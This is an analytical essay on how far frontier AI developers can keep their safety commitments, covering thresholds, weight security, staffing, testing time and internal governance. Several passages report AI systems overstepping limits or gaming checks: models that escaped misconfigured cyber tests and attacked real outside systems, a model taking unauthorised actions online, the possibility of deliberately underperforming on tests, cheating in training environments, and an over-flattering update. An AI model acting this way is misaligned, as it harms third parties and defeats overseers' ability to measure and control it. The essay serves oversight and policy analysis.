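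A more direct method is to have people do practical work in a laboratory, some with access to a model and others with only ordinary resources, and compare how well each group does. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that, by the time they finish, more powerful models are available.

The delay matters more when the result is that an old model made little difference, because a stronger model might help people much more. If the old model helped people a great deal, the result would still be a useful warning, since a stronger one would probably help them at least as much. But to justify releasing a model without stricter safeguards, a developer needs evidence that it makes little difference, and by the time that evidence arrives, few people still want to use the model that was tested.

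In February 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

Collman and colleagues make a more basic objection to thresholds. A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. Better elicitation or further training might draw out more, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly on the test. They argue that developers who treat a test score as an upper limit will miss dangerous abilities in exactly the models that matter most.

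AI that accelerates its own development is probably a harder case than biology, where researchers at least know what sort of trial would help. Khan argues that a duty to track progress cannot bind anyone until the field agrees on how to measure it. In November 2026, Anthropic made two differing statements about the threshold for this kind of AI, which illustrates the difficulty.

A promise to determine whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds therefore often fails the first test. But a developer can make an easier promise: to add safeguards unless it can show that the model is well below the threshold. Anthropic's policy worked this way when the company released Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic explained at the time. A developer can follow this rule without a precise measurement, as long as it is willing to act on doubt. The rule is practical while the next set of safeguards is available.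 If nobody can build them, the developer must stop until the doubt is resolved, which gives it a strong reason to resolve the doubt in its own favour.

### Protecting model weights from states

Most of the safeguards that nobody can yet build are those meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing model weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, about how to protect weights from different attackers. It defined five security levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

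| Level | Attacks that the system should be able to stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs, and completely untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
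| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the attacker gives to stealing the weights. RAND estimates that each of the leading states can mount more than 100 SL4-level operations a year but gives top priority to only a handful, which are the kind SL5 is meant to withstand.

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 have similar names but are different standards. SL3 covers insiders generally, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights.

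At SL4, a company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and must accept much more inconvenience for its staff. At SL5, the weights must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when they are in use for customers. Developers make money by offering models over the internet, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", in the finding that Anthropic later cited.

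RAND's experts agreed closely about the lower security levels but not about the higher ones. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The details of SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as a rough compromise between these views.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that no developer has reached SL5 and that probably none has fully reached SL4. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from cybercriminals and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. In its risk reports from early 2026, Anthropic claimed protection only against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders (*Exploring Systems-Thinking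 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). In an undated talk, *Security*, the head of a task force on SL5 estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This was her own estimate, because companies don't publish this information.

The *International AI Safety Report* also found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. RAND had already counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time.

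The same task force has produced the most detailed plan for reaching SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft in March, after consultation with security staff from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The plan is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of anything public.

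Several of the obstacles are outside a developer's control. AI chips need built-in protections that keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. The protections in current commercial chips are not good enough, and chipmakers take years to design better ones. The draft also limits how much data can leave the isolated area that holds the weights, so a developer may no longer be able to train one model across several sites. It requires screening all outside data for hidden attacks on the model, but reliable screening is an unsolved research problem. Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further, saying SL5 needs measures "far beyond what private firms can provide".

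SL5 therefore fails the first and third tests, and the second looks doubtful. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. On current trends, AI will probably automate that research before anyone reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security + Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement concerned a lower bar than full automation, a doubling of the pace of progress, but it came at least a year before the earliest date in the task force's plan.

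### Should developers promise only what they can achieve?

Karnofsky argues that a safety goal changes a company most when it is ambitious but achievable. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and bases his argument on what he later saw there. Resistance to jailbreaks was a demanding goal that turned out to be within reach, and people in many departments worked towards it. The ASL-3 security goal had more mixed results, because staff could read it either as achievable but not very ambitious, or as ambitious but not reasonably achievable.

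The goals for later models were far out of reach. Staff generally understood them to include protection against state attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He thinks such unreachable goals also do harm, because they distort a company's priorities and its assessment of its own risks.

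Anthropic's current policy follows this reasoning. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, points out that SL4 now appears only among the measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, while the company still commits to ASL-3. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to prefer honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They also thought Anthropic could have promised more with little downside, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

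Collman and colleagues argue instead that a developer should start by estimating the total risk of what it is doing, including risks that nobody has thought of yet, and halt if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They cite NASA as an organisation that often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. If a developer cannot build the safeguards that a model needs, they argue, it shouldn't build the model yet and must have "the discipline to stop". They wrote before Anthropic's rewrite, so they were not answering Karnofsky, but the two positions are hard to reconcile.

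Karnofsky's main reply is that one company stopping alone may not make anyone safer. Some rivals would treat its pause as an opportunity, and he expects that in the current political climate the company would look alarmist and persuade few people. He doesn't rule out a pause, but he doubts that anyone can specify in advance when it would be right. The MIRI proposal also has a practical weakness, because if Anthropic can't establish whether a model has crossed a single biological threshold, its estimate of total risk would be even more open to dispute. Collman and colleagues accept that the estimate may be a guess, but argue that stating it is still better because others can then criticise it. That is a good reason to publish an estimate, but a guess would be a weak basis for a commitment that outsiders are supposed to enforce.

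But Karnofsky's argument makes the old promise sound harder to keep than it was. A company can comply with an if-then commitment either by having the safeguards ready or by stopping, and stopping requires no new science. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues noticed that this promise had disappeared by 2025. Although the safeguards were out of reach, the company could still have met the commitment by stopping, at great expense. A grader should therefore assess separately how hard the safeguards are to build and how much it would cost the company to wait for them.

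Karnofsky's view has more evidence behind it so far as a prediction of what developers will do. Anthropic met the demanding goal it could see how to reach, and dropped its promise to pause when it decided the next ones were unreachable. His view is less helpful for deciding what developers ought to promise, because what they can achieve depends on how long they are willing to wait and how early they start. SL5 would demand far more than the training delay Anthropic accepted in November 2026, because developers would have to start constructing buildings and working with chipmakers years in advance. If they put off that work because SL5 is out of reach today, it will still be out of reach in 2028.

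## Do developers have the skills, staff, computing power and time?

A company may be unable to implement safeguards that other companies can. For example, at least two developers have built defences that withstand common jailbreaks, but a third might lack staff with the necessary skills, or might have them but give them too few resources. Alaga and colleagues therefore list competence and resources as separate indicators. They count time, money and talent as resources, and also social and political capital when a commitment depends on unusual partnerships or a government's help, such as protecting model weights from states.

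A shortage of experienced staff takes longer to fix than a shortage of money. A company can double a budget in a day, but it may need a year or more to build a team that has run difficult tests before.

### Signs of competence

The best evidence that a company can do something is that it has already done it. OpenAI says it can quickly withdraw a model update worldwide, and it did so in 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai claims the same ability and says it has tested it within the past year, but it cites no public case. Both companies were answering a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

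Outsiders can also see some of a company's hiring and departures. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, warning of risks. A resignation like this suggests that someone was unhappy, but it is weak evidence about how much skill remains, because outsiders rarely know how many colleagues stayed, who replaced the person, or whether anyone else could do the same work. The loss of a whole team is more informative.

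### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

By 2026 Anthropic had considerable experience testing its models for dangerous cyber abilities, having run such tests since February 2025, often with specialist partners. Its track record would probably have earned it a high mark for competence, but some of its tests had a basic fault that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a practice network that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the networks. Because Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other, the test machines were online, and neither company knew. Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations, in cases dating back to April.

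Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and identified all three cases by the next day.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic staff found more test runs with internet access that the first search had missed. These included a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found no other cases as serious as these four, which all occurred in tests built by the same partner. It also corrected its July explanation, which had relied too heavily on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation.

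The fault was not hard to prevent, and preventing it required no new science. Anthropic listed several checks that could have caught it, such as confirming before each test that every route to the internet was closed, watching the logs during tests, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. The company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several.

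A shortage of resources doesn't explain the failure well either. In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide drive to improve security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. But Anthropic overlooked safety tests in this drive, especially those involving outside partners. For most tests, it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records. Its later search of 481 million records suggests that it could have checked many more. Anthropic had the people and the computing power but had not recognised where the danger was, which is a failure of competence.

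Running a dangerous test safely is a different skill from measuring what a model can do, so a company may be good at one and careless about the other. If a test's real conditions differ from its description, the score is also harder to interpret, because the model may have had help that the testers didn't know about.

Anthropic found these cases itself and published them, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. A developer that never checked its old tests would have nothing to report, so the cases don't show that Anthropic is less competent than its rivals. They are a better reason to lower one's estimate of the whole industry's competence. They also weren't clearly breaches of Anthropic's safety framework because, as Williams and Freund point out, the February 2026 version had dropped its references to cyber operations.

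Anthropic paused its cyber tests and then changed how it runs them. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. They should verify before every test that the environment is sealed, check that the task can be solved, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor it in real time. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

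### How far outside evaluators can help

A company can make up for missing skills by hiring outside specialists. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute. SecureBio has worked on biological risks for OpenAI and Meta. A specialist that works with several companies' models can gain experience that staff at any one company would lack.

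Outside experts can also find weak reasoning that a developer's own staff have missed or accepted. Anthropic, which has many skilled researchers, argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material, and judged in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been very low.

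There are too few of these specialists to test everything. METR did not directly evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Developers also tend to use the same firms. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes its partners as the world's top frontier laboratories. A mistake by one of these firms could therefore affect several developers' tests.

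Evaluators have security problems too. The British AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the spring of 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. Later, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Each new partner with access to an unreleased model or confidential records gives attackers another target.

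An evaluator's skill is also of limited use without access. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report using only the report itself, so the reviewers could not check it against the company's records. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers expected future reviews to have different terms.

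A developer therefore needs enough skill to choose its partners well and check their work. In the misconfigured tests, bringing in a specialist meant each company could misunderstand what the other had done. Most outside evaluators only test and advise, so the developer's own staff still have to protect the weights, repair the training process and run the safeguards every day.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

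OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for AI safety in July 2023. It announced a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over those four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team.

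This work needs computing power because researchers often have to train and test many models to find out whether a method of controlling them works. Without enough chips, skilled researchers spend their time waiting or study models too small to be informative.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune relied on anonymous sources, but their account fits Leike's public statement.

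Even so, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. OpenAI had not said how much computing power it would provide each year, so it could have planned to provide most of it near the end. The four years run until July 2027, and the company could in theory still provide the promised amount through other teams. The 20% also applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company obtained more chips. Outsiders had no published accounts to check, and learned of the shortage only from former employees.

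### What companies disclosed in 2026

The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine companies for the July 2026 edition of its index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered but left some questions blank. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer. The last column below shows how far each company says it has put its safety framework into practice.

| Company | Technical safety staff | Longest access for an outside tester | Status of safety framework |
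|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No figure | No figure | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | No figure | Two to three weeks | Implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | Two to three weeks | Fully implemented |
| Meta | No figure | No figure | Substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | 10 or more | No outside testing | None published |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No answer | No answer | No answer |

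The institute asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, Anthropic described several teams, and Meta named two, but a team's name doesn't show how many people are on it. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Since xAI did not respond, the lack of evidence could reflect secrecy as well as staffing, but either would be a reason to doubt its promises.

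Companies are more willing to announce that they are moving people. Anthropic gave figures for its spring transfers and for those it announced in November. These figures show that safety can sometimes take priority over product work, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many people were already doing the work and how long the new ones will stay. The spring transfers were temporary, and by early summer most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous jobs.

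Published budgets reveal little about how well a company funds its own framework. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, committed to investing at least $1 billion within a year. The money is for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, which includes independent testing and safety research. This commitment doesn't show what OpenAI spends on, say, testing its next model. Companies also advertise what they pay for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new one, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first to defeat GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. These rewards are for single discoveries and don't show total spending, since a company could advertise a large reward but rarely pay it.

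There seem to be no public figures on what share of its computing power any leading developer devoted to safety in 2025 or 2026, and the institute's survey did not cover it. Such figures would be hard to compare anyway. One company might count only its alignment experiments, while another might include the classifiers that screen every customer's messages. Training that makes a model more honest could count as safety work or as ordinary product development.

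### Time for testing

The evidence on testing time is a little better. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark, but less plausible for an expert's search for unexpected dangers.

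In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was two to three weeks, so other testers may have had less. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also limited how heavily testers could use the models, though they allowed more use than ordinary customers get. Testing can also finish before the public release but after the company has started using the model itself. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, while Meta's finished before that stage.

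The laboratory trials that would best show whether a model helps people make biological weapons take far longer than a few weeks. The Future of Life Institute found no reports of new trials of this kind for the latest models from any of the nine companies, though Anthropic and Google had reported human trials for earlier models. Anthropic describes such trials as part of its general process but did not run one for Claude Opus 4.7. The reason may be lack of time, or that Anthropic judged the model broadly similar to its predecessor.

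A company's own reviewers can also run short of time. Anthropic tries to remove training tasks that a model can complete by cheating, because it has found that rewarding cheating can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them and reinstated those only once they were fixed.

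Anthropic deserves some credit for giving its reviewers a month to catch up. The episode also shows why headcount can mislead, since a team that is large enough in January may be too small by April if its workload doubles. The extra time did not solve everything. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

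### Should developers promise a minimum?

Williams and Freund think the minimum staffing or investment they proposed for Anthropic's safety goals would make the company more accountable. It would also give outsiders an earlier warning. If a company aims to meet a difficult security standard in 2029, too little spending in 2027 would be a sign that it is likely to fail.

An obvious objection is that a developer's resources are weak evidence of its results. Anthropic had experienced staff, a specialist partner and a large security drive under way, and it still left test machines connected to the internet. A company could also meet a staffing target by relabelling product engineers as safety staff. Grading safety frameworks presents a similar difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they describe the required processes, and acknowledges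 that a company could score well by promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

This is a good reason not to treat spending as proof of safety, but a weak reason to reject a minimum, because a team of two will almost certainly fail at a task that needs fifty people, even though a large team may fail too. Results are also hard to observe in advance. Nobody outside a company can tell whether its weights are safe from a spy agency, and the first clear evidence might be a theft. Where outsiders can measure results, as FAR.AI did when it tried to break developers' safeguards against misuse, they should rely on those results more than on any budget.

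The 20% pledge suggests that a better promise would state a yearly amount, define what counts as safety work, and have someone outside the company check the figures. It would also make sense to tie minimum staffing for reviewing tests or training environments to the workload, for example by promising to resolve every warning within a set number of days.

Testing time may be the best place to start, because the testers would know at once if a company broke its promise. A developer could promise outside evaluators at least four weeks with a model before release. It would have to specify a nearly final version, since otherwise it could comply by handing over an early one and changing it afterwards. It would also have to let the evaluators say publicly how long they had, so that outsiders could verify the promise. Four weeks might still be too short for some tests.

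## Who is responsible inside the company, and can they stop a release?

More time for testing helps only if somebody at the company has both the duty and the power to act on the results. Suppose a tester finds, two days before a model's planned launch, that it gives dangerous help with a pathogen. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on who has to report the danger, who makes sure that they do, and whether the product team can ignore them.

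### Ownership, oversight and empowerment

In the GovAI rubric, ownership means it is clear who must do the work, oversight means someone supervises it, and empowerment means the people doing it have the resources and independence they need. A company can have any two of these without the third. For example, a company's framework might require it to test before every release whether the model helps with biological weapons. The company has oversight if a committee reviews the results, and empowerment if its testers have plenty of time and independence. But it lacks ownership if the staff biologists and an outside contractor each think the other is running the hardest test, so nobody runs it.

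Suppose the company makes one scientist responsible for all the tests and gives her everything she asks for, but nobody checks her work. Without this oversight, no one notices when she drops the slowest test, which she feels sure would find nothing. If the company then appoints a careful supervisor but lets the head of product set the launch date, the scientist may get three days for three weeks of work. She and her supervisor both object in writing, but the model is released anyway because neither has the power to delay it.

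Outsiders will find it hardest to spot when the people responsible for safety lack the power to stop a release, because the organisation chart still looks complete. They usually hear about it from staff. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

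Outsiders may not know who is responsible even when staff do. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversees this work. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks. That could matter if a danger involves two areas, for example if a model hacks into computers to get more computing power for improving itself. One executive over all three areas can provide that full view, but only if she has enough time and staff to examine them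 together.

### The Three Lines Model

Alaga and colleagues suggest the Three Lines Model as one way to assign these responsibilities. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the model, and banks and insurers have long used versions of it.

The first line consists of the people whose ordinary work creates the risk. At an AI developer, these are the researchers who train a model and the product teams who sell it. Before a release, they run the required tests, build the safeguards, and write the argument that the model is safe enough to launch.

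Specialists in risk, security and compliance form the second line. They help the first line follow the rules and also challenge it. For a model release, they would check the tests against the framework's requirements, ask for any that are missing, and question the conclusion before an executive decides. They should not lose anything if the launch is late.

The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the release. Its staff might pick five launches from the past year and check the records to see whether the first two lines did their jobs. They report to the board of directors because they may have to criticise the chief executive's decisions.

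A safety team can belong to either of the first two lines. Engineers who build classifiers to block dangerous questions are in the first line, and someone else should judge whether those classifiers are good enough. This is difficult for AI developers, because the few people who understand a new model well enough to assess it are often those who built it. Jonas Schuett, one of the rubric's designers, argued in a 2023 paper that the three lines model could still help AI companies find gaps in how they cover risks and help boards supervise management.

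In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had assigned ownership and oversight, but responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The layers that AI companies agreed to set up under the White House accord of September 2026 resemble the three lines and could fail in the same way.

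### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Developers can follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to define who is responsible for systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A developer can presume it has done this properly if it adopts an arrangement close to the three lines.

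Under that arrangement, a committee of the board or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate.

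Developers that sign the Code also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to give the staff who assess risks enough independence to do so without bias. These two promises closely match the rubric's two indicators of empowerment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

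OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, assigns responsibility to two companies rather than to named people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code, with the Irish company's directors overseeing systemic risk. A regulator can use this to identify which company to fine, but someone trying to predict a release decision needs to know which executive will make it. The full version may well name that person, and the summary refers readers to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework for more detail.

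### Who decides at five developers

The table compares the arrangements that five developers have made public. OpenAI's row draws partly on the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe frameworks from 2025, and later versions may assign the roles more clearly.

| Company | Who owns the framework | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
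|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts, and sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary in some cases | Risk Reports, decisions and internal criticism, usually after approval |
| OpenAI | Senior staff for each risk area, under the head of safety | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, and its Safety and Security Committee | Whatever reports the committee asks for |
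| Google DeepMind | No named person | Internal safety experts | Internal councils | Unclear | Not specified |
| Meta | No named person | Internal and outside experts | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | "Risk owners" whom it intended to appoint | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Under its framework, Google DeepMind sends the plan for handling a potentially dangerous model to internal governance bodies, and the framework lists three councils as examples. With several councils, each may assume that another will object. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment. The company told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, which could be consistent with the reviewers' finding if the framework never required the company to give one person or council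 the power to halt a deployment.

Naming the person who can stop a release doesn't guarantee that a company will follow its safety commitments, but it takes very little effort. If a company won't say who that is, outsiders can't find out afterwards whether the person was consulted or overruled.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company implements the policy. The officer approves decisions to train or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures the work has enough resources, and handles reports that someone has broken the rules. The officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

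For a Risk Report, Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for weak reasoning and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust only after they have decided.

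Sending the criticism along with the report is a good rule because it lets directors see what the staff disagreed about, but they see it after the decision. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it can release a model between reports. For an ordinary release, the only approval the policy clearly requires is the officer's.

One exception gives the board and the Trust more power. Anthropic may argue that a risky model adds little danger because other companies' models are already as dangerous. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Williams and Freund's review of version 3.0 described the condition more broadly, as covering decisions based partly on such a comparison. This difference could determine whether the board gets a vote. The officer's duties include interpreting the policy,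 so the officer could end up deciding whether a decision needs anyone else's approval.

The officer's independence is also open to question. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder probably has more influence over the chief executive than a hired compliance manager would, so this choice may have empowered the officer. But a chief science officer helps build the models, which puts him in the first line, and the Code's arrangement would keep anyone in charge of research out of the monitoring role. The policy's governance section also has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal.

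### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is meant to be a check on both of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the original plan, in which five trustees with no financial interest in the company would gradually gain the right to choose more of its directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

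In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and made regular briefings of the trustees a formal requirement. But the policy gives the Trust no veto over an ordinary release. If the trustees think the chief executive is about to break a commitment, their strongest remedy is to replace directors, after which the board can replace the chief executive. That could take weeks, and customers would already be using the model by then.

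The Trust can choose most of Anthropic's board, but it may not have a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explained in early October that the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of its four was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He would therefore have won a dispute that split the board along those lines. The post also pointed out that the agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders can't check how shareholders might dissolve it.

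When Anthropic went public in November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), it changed its share structure. The seven founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a special share, though not in the election of the Trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust is independent of the founders, but its decisions are not final.

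Anthropic stresses that the trustees hold no shares in the company. In announcing the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But the prospect of a job at the company could also influence a trustee. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but other trustees now know that such a move is possible. A rule barring trustees from working for the company for two years after leaving would remove the doubt about their independence.

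The trustees also need to understand what they are reviewing. After Stubbs joined in October, the four serving trustees came from global health, national security policy, economics and astrophysics. All four have run large institutions or projects, but Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Paul Christiano, an original trustee and a leading alignment researcher, left in 2024. The power to call in outside reviewers may make up for some of the gaps in the trustees' expertise, if they know when to use it.

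### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from several parts of the company, reviews a new model's test results and safeguards and advises whether they are good enough. OpenAI may ask outside experts to help the group assess a planned release. The company then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations.

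Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they choose) makes the final decision. On paper, the Safety Advisory Group has oversight but little power of its own. Leadership appoints its members, can reject its advice, and can decide without it, so the group can't block a release by delaying its recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand information from leadership, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would keep the authority to halt a model's release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. This is the clearest formal veto at any of the five developers. But Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release,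 because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the committee is willing to use its veto.

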